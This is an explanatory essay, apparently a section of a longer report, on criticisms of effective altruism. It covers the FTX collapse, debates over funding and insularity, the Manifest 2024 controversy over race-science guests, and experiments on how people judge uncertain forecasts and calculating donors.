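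In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that former Alameda colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, from 2018 onwards that he was dishonest and negligent. None of those colleagues had foreseen a fraud on this scale. Cremer had met Bankman-Fried in 2018, when a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes. She flew to Oxford for a trial and found the atmosphere strange. All the candidates were effective altruists picked by a central figure in the movement. On the EA Forum, a commenter who gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried was heavily downvoted and eventually deleted the comment.

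Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that the charity's staff or trustees had known about the fraud. But some leaders had reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's honesty, which should have led them to ask for audited accounts before they let so much depend on him. *Sadly, FTX*, written just after the collapse, asks why those who saw trouble coming had not spoken up more forcefully. Several had spoken to the people in charge, but nobody had a duty to investigate.

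Forecasters did no better. The combined forecast of Metaculus users gave FTX about a 1.3% chance of defaulting on its customers' deposits during 2022. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.97, close to the worst possible. One miss doesn't prove that the crowd was badly calibrated, because events with a 1.3% chance should happen about once in 77 tries. But it shows how little a forecasting site can do when the important facts are private, since the people who knew most about Alameda's early troubles had little reason to post about them there.

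Professional investors, who had valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022, missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investment firms, lost about $214 million, and Singapore's state investor Temasek lost $275 million. Both had more money at stake than any of the movement's philosophers, and more practice in reading accounts. Their failure is good evidence that effective altruists were not unusually gullible about FTX.

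It excuses them less on the question of risk. Sequoia had made most of its investment through a fund in which FTX accounted for less than 3% of the capital, so the fund could easily survive a total loss. The movement was more exposed, because Bankman-Fried was its most famous member and the source of much of its new money. Mounk, in *The problem with effective altruism*, adds that many of its intellectual leaders were his close friends. A month before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) described how rich believers were starting to put millions into longtermist projects such as his Future Fund. People could have seen the danger of relying on one person whose wealth was mostly in cryptocurrency without foreseeing a crime.

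Bankman-Fried had also been open about his attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep playing. With some caveats, he said yes. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so someone who strictly maximizes expected value should always play another round. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

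Most effective altruists would refuse that game, and some of their leaders had warned against this way of thinking. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky published an essay on the dangers of maximising any one thing. Still, anyone who heard Bankman-Fried's answer could have inferred how he might treat other people's money. The movement had plenty of tools for analysing such a bet in theory but did not apply them to its own donor.

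It is less clear that Cremer's reforms would have helped. She thinks whistleblower incentives and democratic grantmaking would probably have reduced the damage. But she proposed giving institutions five years to halve their reliance on EA donors, and FTX failed nine months after she met MacAskill. Democratic grantmaking would have changed who decided where Bankman-Fried's money went, but members might have been just as happy to accept the money. A rule requiring someone independent to follow up complaints about large donors would have had a better chance of helping.

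Dylan Matthews disclosed in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) that his section of the site had received a $200,000 grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation. He argued that the movement needed much stronger guardrails, and blamed an immature culture more than longtermism or billionaires' money. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"* that Matthews was importantly right about some of this but then took it in the wrong direction.

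Cremer's essay appeared two months after the collapse and was received fairly warmly on the EA Forum. In the discussion of Griffes (2023), *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, one reader disliked a few potshots but thought many of her concerns were legitimate, and wanted people to act on the ones they agreed with instead of only talking about them. *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* also supported her and proposed carrying out her recommendations.

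### Thorstad's challenge to the arithmetic

In a long series of posts on his blog, Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised how effective altruists form beliefs. He also discusses the subject in an interview, *David Thorstad: evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*. He thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that effective altruists are too quick to attach numbers to questions they know very little about. He also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which concern shifts towards the dangers that are hardest to check. For example, nobody can easily show that an estimate of the danger from a future AI is too high, because its motives can't be calculated the way an asteroid's path can.

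One of his papers finds a problem in the case for longtermism itself. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, for ever. The expected number of centuries it will survive is:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

Suppose someone removes all of this century's risk and leaves the later risks alone. The expected number of centuries rises from 4 to 5. If the risk is only 1% per century, it rises from 99 to 100. So if every century is equally valuable, making this one perfectly safe is worth one extra century, however dangerous the world is. That is a lot, but far less than the astronomical sums in Bostrom's example.

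Longtermists can answer that the risk won't stay the same. Toby Ord and others expect it to fall sharply if humanity gets through the present dangerous period, in which case each century of safety now could lead to a very long future. The case for spending on extinction risk therefore depends on believing both that the danger is high today and that it will become extremely low and stay there, and these two beliefs are in tension.

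Thorstad developed much of this work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. A donor within the movement was therefore supporting a philosopher who attacked one of its central arguments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors tolerate only shallow criticism. Cremer's correspondents may still have been right to be afraid, since a junior researcher on a short grant may have more to lose.

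### Where the money goes

In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in November 2026, Jacob Davis argues that the movement is insular in how it spends its money. He accepts that malaria nets are a good use of money but complains that the movement now spends most of its money on something else. By his count, of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. He thinks much of the AI money supports conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a small, privileged group of effective altruists.

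Davis also applies the movement's own tests for choosing causes. Like Ahmed, he argues that AI safety is no longer neglected. His evidence is that Anthropic, which he calls a leading AI safety organisation, has just gone public, valued at around $1.5 trillion. He doesn't think the problem is tractable either, because nobody has a robust technical plan for making advanced AI safe. Some safety research has even made AI systems more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous.

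The point about capabilities is serious, and many effective altruists share it. The other points are weaker. A company's market value reflects what investors expect it to earn, which is little evidence of how much anyone spends on safety. The lack of a plan could be a reason to fund more research, if the problem is important enough.

Davis's totals also can't establish the claim in his headline, because they sort grants by cause. A grant for AI safety might go to a group of friends in Berkeley or to a university laboratory whose staff have never read the EA Forum. To show that the movement is funding itself, someone would have to find out how many recipients are run by its members, then do the same for another field. Nobody finds it suspicious that cancer charities mostly fund cancer researchers. Funding within a field becomes a problem when the same small group also judges the quality of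 the work, as Karnofsky found when he could name no outside experts on AI risk.

Coefficient Giving has also made a $1 billion grant to GiveWell, more than the total of the 2025 grants that Davis counts. In *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a forum user quotes the grantmaker as calling it a "one-off surge", so it may not change the usual pattern. Still, GiveWell passes most of its money on to health programs in poor countries.

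Caroline Ellison's return is a stranger example of how closely the network holds together. She ran Alameda and went to prison for her part in the fraud, but in 2026 she joined Manifund, a platform that directs money to projects, many linked to effective altruism. Chen and Carol (2026) write in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she had already worked there for two months under the pseudonym "Carol". Austin Chen, who hired her, believes that people who admit their faults and serve their sentences deserve another chance. He also writes that he felt indebted to Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which had provided early money for the prediction market Manifold and paid for the retreat that drew him into the movement and the conference where he met his wife.

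Employers who give former prisoners a second chance usually earn praise, and Ellison is only one employee. Chen was also open about his reasons once he had revealed who she was. But his story illustrates insularity in one person's life, because it is hard to expect someone to judge a fund impartially when it has helped them find work, friends and a spouse.

### The defence

The 2026 post *Effective altruism has very good epistemics* answers the critics directly. Its author works for Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill also works, and used to wonder whether effective altruists had properly checked their main ideas. Meeting the leaders reassured the author, who found them brilliant and unusually careful, and who describes MacAskill immediately raising strong objections to arguments the author had been thinking about for days.

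The rest of the case is about results. The author credits effective altruists with early warnings about pandemics and powerful AI, and with defending overseas health aid before the Trump administration cut it. The author also says they give up convenient beliefs, since few of them exaggerate how much water data centres use, though people who fear AI have a reason to. On Bankman-Fried, the author argues that most people thought well of him, the markets missed the fraud, and effective altruists condemned him quickly once it came out.

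Some of these points hold up well. The investors' record supports the point about fraud, and the restraint about water use is what a critic of motivated reasoning should hope to see. The early attention to AI was also a success, although the forecasting tournament did not support the further claim that AI will probably cause extinction. But the list includes no failures apart from Bankman-Fried, and epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for decades. The testimony about the leaders is sincere, but Cremer would expect it, because she thinks admiration for clever leaders is one of the habits that discourage criticism.

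Commenters on the forum raised other problems. The author had counted the spread of longtermism as a success because the arguments for it are strong. One reader called this backwards, since longtermism is partly a commitment to certain values and can't prove that the community reasons well. The same reader pointed out that people tend to write 1% for an implausible claim when they might mean one in 100,000, because percentages are the usual way to state a probability. Another thought the cuts to aid had embarrassed the movement more than they vindicated it. Critics had long complained that effective altruists focused on small, efficient charities and neglected politics, and then politicians did more damage than those charities could repair.

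Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, prefers to judge it by the people it has helped. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, cites GiveWell's figures of $1.4 billion directed to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. These are GiveWell's own estimates, but many are based on trials of malaria nets and similar programs. Insularity matters least in this part of the movement, because outside researchers ran many of those trials and would have noticed if the nets didn't work.

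### How much of the charge has evidence

The evidence for concentrated funding is strong and rarely disputed. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog, reports that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The movement's dependence on one couple is partly the fault of other donors for not giving more, but it still means that a researcher who falls out with a single grantmaker may have few other sources of funding.

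The evidence of fear is weaker, because it rests mostly on private messages and anonymous accounts. But several critics tell similar stories, and Cremer and Kemp put their names to theirs. It is reasonable to believe both this testimony and the forum's friendly comments, and to conclude that many effective altruists take criticism well but some people are still afraid to offer it.

Claims that the group is closed to the world go too far. By November 2026, news reports such as eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentioned accusations of cult-like behaviour. Cremer herself rejects the word "cult". Most groups have odd customs that hold them together, and she thinks the label stops people from learning how ordinary status-seeking can change anyone's idea of being good.

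Leaders heard specific warnings, in the complaints about Bankman-Fried and in Cremer's list, and left the arrangements as they were. This is the hardest part of the charge to answer, and it may soon matter again. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* predicts a wave of donations from people whom AI companies have made rich. If that happens, much of the money will once more depend on a few people in one volatile industry, and this time the movement's researchers will also be judging whether that industry's products are safe.

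## The Manifest conference and the norm of open discussion

Cremer complained that effective altruists listen mostly to people who already agree with them. Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets, drew the opposite complaint in June 2024, when its guests included people associated with race science. Race science is the claim that races differ genetically in intelligence or behaviour. Its supporters often call it "human biodiversity", and mainstream geneticists reject it. The dispute tested a norm that many rationalists value highly, that of judging a claim on its merits regardless of who makes it or what it is associated with.

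### Who came and why

The prediction-market company Manifold and the grants platform Manifund organised Manifest together. They rented Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong. *Announcing Manifest 2023* (2023) invited everyone in the forecasting, EA and LessWrong communities to the first conference. *Come to Manifest 2024* (2024) extended the invitation to economists, journalists and technologists, and gave a target of 500 to 700 attendees.

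Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests. He defended his choices in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), which lists the 57 speakers featured on the conference's website. Most were uncontroversial, such as the statistician Nate Silver and Javier Prieto, who had analysed Open Philanthropy's predictions. Chen looked for notable people who had something interesting to share and whom attendees would enjoy hearing.

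The table shows four of the disputed guests. The objections come from a Guardian report, as summarised in *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), a Quillette article hostile to that report.

| Guest | The Guardian's objection | Why the organisers invited him |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Hanania, political writer | He wrote white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym in the early 2010s | He had publicly supported prediction markets and run a forecasting contest with Manifold |
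| Jonathan Anomaly, academic | He is a "eugenicist" | Chen had been impressed by his talk on screening embryos for genetic traits |
| Brian Chau, campaigner for faster AI development | He had made racist and sexist claims | Chen wanted him to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause |
| Razib Khan, writer | He had written for a far-right magazine and sent a letter to a white-nationalist site | Another Manifold co-founder chose him, and Chen knew less about his work |

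Hanania has since renounced his early writing and said it encouraged racism. Anomaly wrote a paper called "Defending Eugenics", but Quillette argues that by eugenics he means voluntary choices, such as embryo screening, not the forced sterilisation many readers would think of.

### The report and its errors

The Guardian's story appeared on 16 June, a week after the conference. According to Quillette, it alleged that Lightcone had used Sam Bankman-Fried's money to buy Lighthaven, and that conferences there had given racists and eugenicists a platform. The story wrongly described Manifund as a prediction market run by Manifold. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that no FTX money had gone into buying the venue, that the story named the wrong owner, and that he never received the reporters' request for comment. The newspaper took nearly two days to publish corrections. A lawsuit still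 claimed that FTX money had paid for part of the venue. Bankman-Fried was also connected to the conference through his Future Fund, which had given Manifold early funding.

Quillette also objected that the story treated rationalists and technology investors as one movement. Many rationalists want AI development to slow down, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom the story mentioned, wants it to go faster.

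These corrections mattered, but in *[Linkpost] Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, an EA Forum member complained that effective altruists and rationalists on Twitter were discussing almost nothing except the mistakes. They hardly discussed the speakers' ties to racist groups, which nobody had refuted. Who owned the building had no bearing on whether the organisers had invited the right people.

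### What attendees reported

*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), by a pseudonymous attendee, called The Guardian's article flawed but agreed that the conference had given a platform to many problematic people. The writer counted eight special guests at Manifest and a sister event who were associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity". They made up at most 14% of Manifest's 57 speakers, but the writer thought they had attracted attendees who came mainly for those topics and who tested strangers by professing an interest in "demographics". Still, the writer found people extremely friendly and would probably go again.

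A member of the venue's staff replied that the post called people racist without defining the word or giving evidence. Readers could take the word as a serious accusation or as a description of someone's beliefs about genetics. The writer answered that quoting particular conversations would identify the people in them, and suggested that the organisers survey attendees anonymously.

Chen reported that attendees gave Manifest an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it to a friend. That score leaves out people who stayed away, including a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank and would normally have been very keen to attend. The forecaster wanted to talk about forecasting, not help "balance out" guests like Hanania. A volunteer at the event said they would not have come if they had known scientific racism was an acceptable topic there.

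A Black attendee had nearly stayed home because of Hanania. At the conference, they walked past him as someone asked him why Black people did so poorly in so many fields. They enjoyed the weekend anyway, and many of the "edgy" guests were kind to them. But they asked others not to assume that people who felt differently lacked curiosity. Hanania has criticised the effects of American civil rights law, and the attendee pointed out that they have basic rights because of that law.

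### How truth-seeking became a shared project

Rationalists call the norm "decoupling". Someone who decouples can check the statistics in a tobacco company's study without asking who paid for it. Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist who writes about the movement, has described how open argument of this kind became so important to rationalists.

Yudkowsky's Sequences drew on psychology experiments, and many findings in that field later failed to replicate. Rationalists began regularly criticising studies in public, and found that a careful amateur could sometimes spot flaws that professors had missed. Explaining a study's flaws improved other people's beliefs as well as one's own. The community's attention moved from workshops, where individuals learned thinking techniques, to LessWrong and later Lighthaven, where people could criticise one another. Such criticism helps because people rarely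 notice when they are being unfair to someone they dislike, but their friends often do.

In Brennan's account, this method depends on the premise that argument tends to favour true beliefs. Charisma and military force can spread a belief whether or not it is true. If argument is the only reliable way to find the truth, a group that silences someone by any other means, such as censoring them, firing them or ending a friendship over their opinions, makes itself more likely to be wrong. Brennan held unusual views on AI for a long time and does not recall anyone in the movement thinking less of them for it. The people who wrote privately to Cremer had worse experiences.

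The same premise helps explain why effective altruists keep people who care about shrimp welfare in a movement that also buys malaria nets, even though shrimp welfare puts some donors off. A group that is still working out how to do the most good can't safely expel everyone whose answer sounds strange.

Brennan also sees a limit to the norm, because some opinions can silence people much as a ban does. If the first speaker in a discussion says that women are worse at abstract thought, the second speaker is less likely to be a woman, and the group may never hear what she would have said. The reasoning behind the norm implies that organisers should worry about losing the arguments of people who stay away as well as people they exclude.

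Effective altruists disagree about how to handle opinions about race and genetics. Some would tolerate a person until they use a slur, and others would ban anyone who raises the subject. Brennan thinks most members hold ordinary liberal views on race, and that advocates of race science stay around the movement because some members won't expel them.

### Is an invitation a judgement?

Chen argued that a prediction market needs people who disagree enough to bet. He also cited Scott Alexander's advice to "rule thinkers in, not out", meaning that a thinker with a few excellent ideas is worth reading despite many bad ones. The advice works well for reading but is harder to apply at a conference, because ignoring a person nearby is harder than closing a book.

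One of Hanania's defenders had been on his podcast and disliked his provocations. But Hanania was arguing for prediction markets and against factory farming to right-wing readers who seldom heard either argument from effective altruists. The defender thought it would be a real loss if that stopped.

Others replied that an invitation reflects on the host. When someone compared Manifest to a large house party, the forum member Hudson answered that this made matters worse, because people put up with unpleasant colleagues at a professional conference when they have to be there, but a party invitation suggests that the host likes the guest. Chen's own account supports this objection. He admitted that he would not have invited Hanania if he had known him only from Twitter, so he had judged the whole person. Decoupling can help people assess what a speaker says, but it doesn't help an organiser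 choose between speakers.

When another member proposed banning discussion of race science from the EA Forum, Paulson argued that the people demanding exclusion were the exclusionary ones. A ban is exclusionary, but refusing to exclude anyone doesn't bring back the people who have decided not to come. The volunteer saw a paradox in this, because the more open Manifest was to offensive ideas, the fewer other ideas it would attract. Another commenter in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* saw no paradox as long as the organisers were clear about what kind of event it was, since people who minded could stay away, but the volunteer was concerned about losing those people.

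Chen guessed that left-leaning views drove more promising young people away from effective altruism than right-wing guests did. When someone asked for evidence, he called his impression "super vibes-based". People in this community bet on a wide range of questions, but nobody in the discussion estimated how many people either policy would drive away.

One participant suggested a more workable rule, under which organisers could refuse admission only for bad conduct but be more selective about whom they honoured as special guests. Manifest already barred a few people for past misconduct. Hanania could then still buy a ticket and argue with anyone willing, but the organisers would not be recommending him.

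### Two texts by Hanania

The discussion of *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* also showed where decoupling works and where it fails. In one case, reading an essay apart from its author's reputation corrected an error. The professional forecaster had written that Hanania considered they/them pronouns worse than genocide. Other members read the essay and found that Hanania was asking why pronouns made him angrier than genocide did, and that he called this reaction "deranged". The forecaster admitted the mistake and apologised.

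The meaning of one of Hanania's tweets was harder to settle. After Daniel Penny was arrested over the death of Jordan Neely, a Black man, on the New York subway, Hanania wrote that "these people" were animals. Some readers thought he meant Black people. He told a defender who contacted him that he meant criminals and those who make excuses for them, and that he had posted while emotional. The defender thought people should accept this explanation. A critic answered that someone with Hanania's history had to earn that trust, but became less confident after several people with no stake in the argument said they had not read the tweet as racist.

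Both sides were reasoning about probabilities, but the defender began from how often people post carelessly when angry, and the critic from Hanania's record. Someone's past is part of the evidence about what they privately meant. But a reader can check an argument about embryo screening without knowing anything about the person who makes it.

### The donor's objection

On 14 June, two days before The Guardian's story, Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, announced that the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would stop funding several small areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. In a forum comment, Moskovitz wrote that rationalists actively "make room for it" through decoupling norms, even in spaces where they are guests. He did not say what "it" was, but some readers took him to mean racism, particularly at Manifest. Moskovitz did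 not want to discover again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

Chen said that no EA funder had sponsored Manifest, though Open Philanthropy had supported Lightcone. The conference is also unlikely to have been the main cause of the cuts, because Berger had already told the affected grantees by 14 June, only five days after Manifest ended. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast its hosts call one-sided, Habryka says Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. Moskovitz rejected that explanation and said he cared about his responsibility for the effects of his money.

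Rationalists can agree to answer bad ideas only with arguments, but the agreement doesn't bind a donor. Cremer had criticised the dependence on one couple for money, but in this case it could help the people who wanted stricter limits on guests.

### What outsiders and insiders each missed

The Guardian's reporters had not attended, but they noticed that many of the disputed guests had similar associations, a pattern many insiders played down. Chen gave a separate reason for each disputed guest he had personally invited, and several of the reasons were good. Considering guests one at a time protects an unpopular speaker from guilt by association, but it also makes it harder to see what the guests have in common and ask why.

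Insiders knew that most sessions had nothing to do with race, and that people on the same programme often opposed one another. Chen guessed that only 15% to 25% of attendees were effective altruists. But the organisers had advertised on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and some publicity promoted Manifest together with events run by the LessWrong team. Habryka denied that Manifest was a rationalist conference, but one forum member thought that if an outsider asked whether it was, "yes" would be less misleading than "no".

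The association with race science has lasted. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) lists it among the reasons to scrutinize rationalists who now want the public to trust them about AI. A guest list has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, as a strict decoupler would point out, but most people can't check the technical arguments and have to decide whom to believe. For them, the company a community keeps is relevant evidence of its judgement, though weak evidence of its technical knowledge.

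### Manifest in 2025 and 2026

Manifest continued after the controversy, and the organisers did not drop all the disputed guests. The website for Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025* (2025) listed Hanania among those with "good odds" of coming, though he may not have attended. Chen had become an adviser, and two other people led the organising. The main sponsors were Polymarket, Kalshi and the newsletter company Substack, so the conference needed little money from the movement's donors.

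In 2024 Chen described Manifest as "default-open", with no application process to screen attendees. *Come to Manifest 2026*, posted in April 2026 for a conference in June, promised "well-curated attendees" and "clear community guidelines", and asked readers to help find thoughtful, kind people. The organisers presented these as things past attendees valued. They did not mention the dispute and had not yet announced any speakers.

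## Experiments on how people judge odds and calculated giving

People who argued over Manifest were reacting to its guest list and a newspaper report as well as to how rationalists argue, so their dispute is poor evidence of what outsiders think of the reasoning habits. Psychologists can study reactions to the habits separately by describing someone who gives odds, or who calculates where a donation will do the most good, without mentioning effective altruism, and then changing one detail at a time. Most participants are adults who answer online surveys for small payments, so the results apply more to the general public than to scholars, journalists or officials.

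### Giving odds and sounding unsure

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, tested the common assumption that advisers lose trust when they admit uncertainty, using 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In some of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's sports games with the help of advice based on betting markets. In an example from Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), one adviser said the Chicago Cubs would win, while another gave them a 57% chance. Separately, some advisers began with "I am not sure, but". Participants then rated how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy each adviser seemed.

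Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure. They rated advisers who gave a probability as highly as those who said a win was certain, and sometimes higher. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception was that participants disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

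People therefore seem to mind when advisers doubt themselves, but not when advisers describe the world as uncertain. Rationalists express both kinds of uncertainty. A credence of 57% resembles the advice that people did not hold against Gaertig and Simmons's advisers. An epistemic status note, such as the LessWrong commenter's warning about a vague memory and a quick skim, is closer to "I am not sure", and probably makes readers think less of the writer. A writer who hides how weak their evidence is may therefore look more competent than one who admits it.

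Smaller differences in phrasing may matter too. The title of a 2024 paper, *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”*, gives its main result. "I am 90% sure" might likewise be less credible than "there is a 90% chance", although a claim of certainty is not the same as a probability.

People may rate advice highly and still not follow it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied*, tested whether people followed advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In a typical study, people predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some were also told, for example, that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. All participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned small bonuses for accuracy.

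People who saw the range chose the model's prediction about 3 percentage points more often. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies, but it was statistically significant in only five of the ten about sport. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know an exact score isn't very believable, and that a range helps people see when their own guess is far off. The effect did not depend on how good the advice was. Adding a range can therefore make a bad forecaster more persuasive, which is a reason to check forecasters' accuracy scores.

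### Why a range costs less trust than a vague warning

News reports usually give official figures without any indication of uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people to test how readers respond when it is included. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

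The table combines the four experiments and shows how far each addition moved people's answers, compared with giving the figure alone. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Psychologists usually call a change of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Judgement | Range of numbers | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
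| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers who saw the range knew that the true figure was probably within about 5% of the estimate. Those who saw the verbal warning had to guess how large the error might be, and could imagine something much worse. The same vagueness had let Sherman Kent's colleagues agree on "serious possibility" while meaning very different odds. Van der Bles and colleagues also suggest that giving a precise range makes admitting uncertainty look less like incompetence. Being able to say how wrong a figure might be suggests that a statistician has studied the problem.

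One result fits this explanation less well. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range, or changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", made little difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. Readers seem to have noticed whether the uncertainty was expressed in numbers or words, but not how much there was. The word "estimated" did not lower trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

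The pattern also held for migration, which divides the British public. People hostile to immigration already trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the added uncertainty much as everyone else did. Van der Bles and colleagues then tested a numerical range in a real BBC News website article and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Giving unemployment as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", made the figure seem more uncertain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, though, so the result might not hold for a source they distrusted.

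A larger experiment had a similar result. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Adding a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier research in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

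A forecast that AI may cause human extinction differs from all these examples. The unemployment figures described the present, and the games ended within days. The researchers based their sports forecasts and ranges on past results or betting odds, but no such record exists for extinctions caused by AI. That lack of evidence may make the public more sceptical. In three studies with 6,489 participants, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) found that people reacted more strongly to signs that evidence was weak than to signs that it was strong. Gaertig and Simmons also cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when they could not easily check who was accurate. Nobody can soon check a forecast for 2100, so people may prefer a confident forecaster to a careful one.

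### Harming one person and helping strangers

Calculating whom to help also affects what people think of someone's character. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may have to accept two things that most people find uncomfortable. One is hurting someone to save more people, which psychologists call "instrumental harm". The other is giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as a relative's, which they call "impartial beneficence". Effective altruists rely on impartial beneficence whenever they send money abroad instead of spending it close to home, but giving to charity doesn't require instrumental harm.

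In early experiments by Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett, participants learned how someone had answered a dilemma about harm, such as whether to kill one person to save five, and then decided how far to trust that person. They usually preferred people who refused to kill. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) points out an exception in those experiments. When a wounded soldier asked a comrade to kill him so that the enemy could not torture him, participants put more trust in people who would do it.

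In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) compared both kinds of dilemma in four studies with 2,086 American participants. In one study, participants could send up to 30 cents to a partner. The researchers doubled whatever they sent, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all. Participants sent an average of 17 cents to partners who would sacrifice someone to save more lives, and 20 cents to partners who would not. They also rated the partners willing to sacrifice someone as less moral and less warm, by about one standard deviation on each.

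Everett and colleagues think this distrust is reasonable. A strict consequentialist might steal a friend's laptop and give the proceeds to charity, so anyone choosing a friend or business partner has reason to prefer someone who thinks some acts are wrong regardless of the result. Sam Bankman-Fried's customers lost their money in a similar way, although his motives are harder to establish than a hypothetical character's.

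People were much less hostile to impartial helping. In one story, a grandmother won $2,000 and could spend it on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria or on her grandson's car repairs. Buying the nets is close to what effective altruists recommend. Participants read which she chose and why, then judged her character.

### What the studies predict for one donor

Suppose Nora has $2,000 to give away. A clinic in her town would use it to give its patients about two extra years of healthy life in total. A vaccine campaign abroad has a 10% chance of success, but if it succeeds, her donation will account for 100 extra healthy years. The campaign's expected value is ten years (0.1 × 100), five times the clinic's, so she gives to the campaign and tells her neighbours why.

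The studies by Everett and colleagues suggest what the neighbours might think. The table shows, again in standard deviations, how participants rated someone who favoured strangers compared with someone who favoured a relative. In the first study, they judged a woman who had made the choice herself, but in the other three, they judged someone who had only said what another person should do.

| Judgement | Made the choice herself | Said what someone else should do | Likely effect for Nora |
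|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | −1.61 | −1.15 to −1.33 | Falls |
| Warmth | −0.81 | No clear difference | Falls |
| Trust | −0.37 | No difference in money sent or in cooperation | Falls slightly, if at all |
| Competence | No clear difference | No clear difference in one study, −0.42 and −0.27 in the others | Stays the same or falls slightly |
| Morality | No clear difference | No clear difference in two studies, −0.29 in the third | Changes little |
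| Suitability as a friend | −0.87 | −0.39 to −0.58 | Falls |
| Suitability as a political leader | +0.42 | +0.26 in one study, no clear difference in two | Stays the same or rises |

Nora's neighbours would probably think her less loyal and less warm than if she had given to the clinic, but about as moral. The effects should be weaker than in the table, because few people feel they owe a clinic what they owe a grandson. The vaccine campaign might also fail, whereas nobody in the dilemmas had to weigh a 10% chance. Neighbours who would admire a gift of mosquito nets might think Nora had gambled with the money.

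The difference in warmth between the columns may come from the relationship, because someone who leaves her own grandson with a broken car can seem colder than someone who gives the same advice to a stranger. But the later studies also combined warmth with sociability, and the first study had only 192 participants, so this explanation is uncertain.

Surprisingly, people don't give calculating donors more credit for competence. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* (2021) found that people associated a willingness to sacrifice one person for many with competence, and refusal with warmth. But Everett and colleagues found no competence advantage for people who would make the sacrifice, so effective altruists can't count on seeming competent to make up for seeming cold.

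### How the donor decided

*Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) reports seven studies of how people judge donors. Participants considered donors who deliberated about cost-effectiveness less moral, and less desirable as friends or partners, than donors who empathised with the people they were helping.

The participants also knew that others would think this way. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to choose causes that evoked more empathy but did less good per dollar. So some donors may agree with effective altruists in private but give to something else when others are watching.

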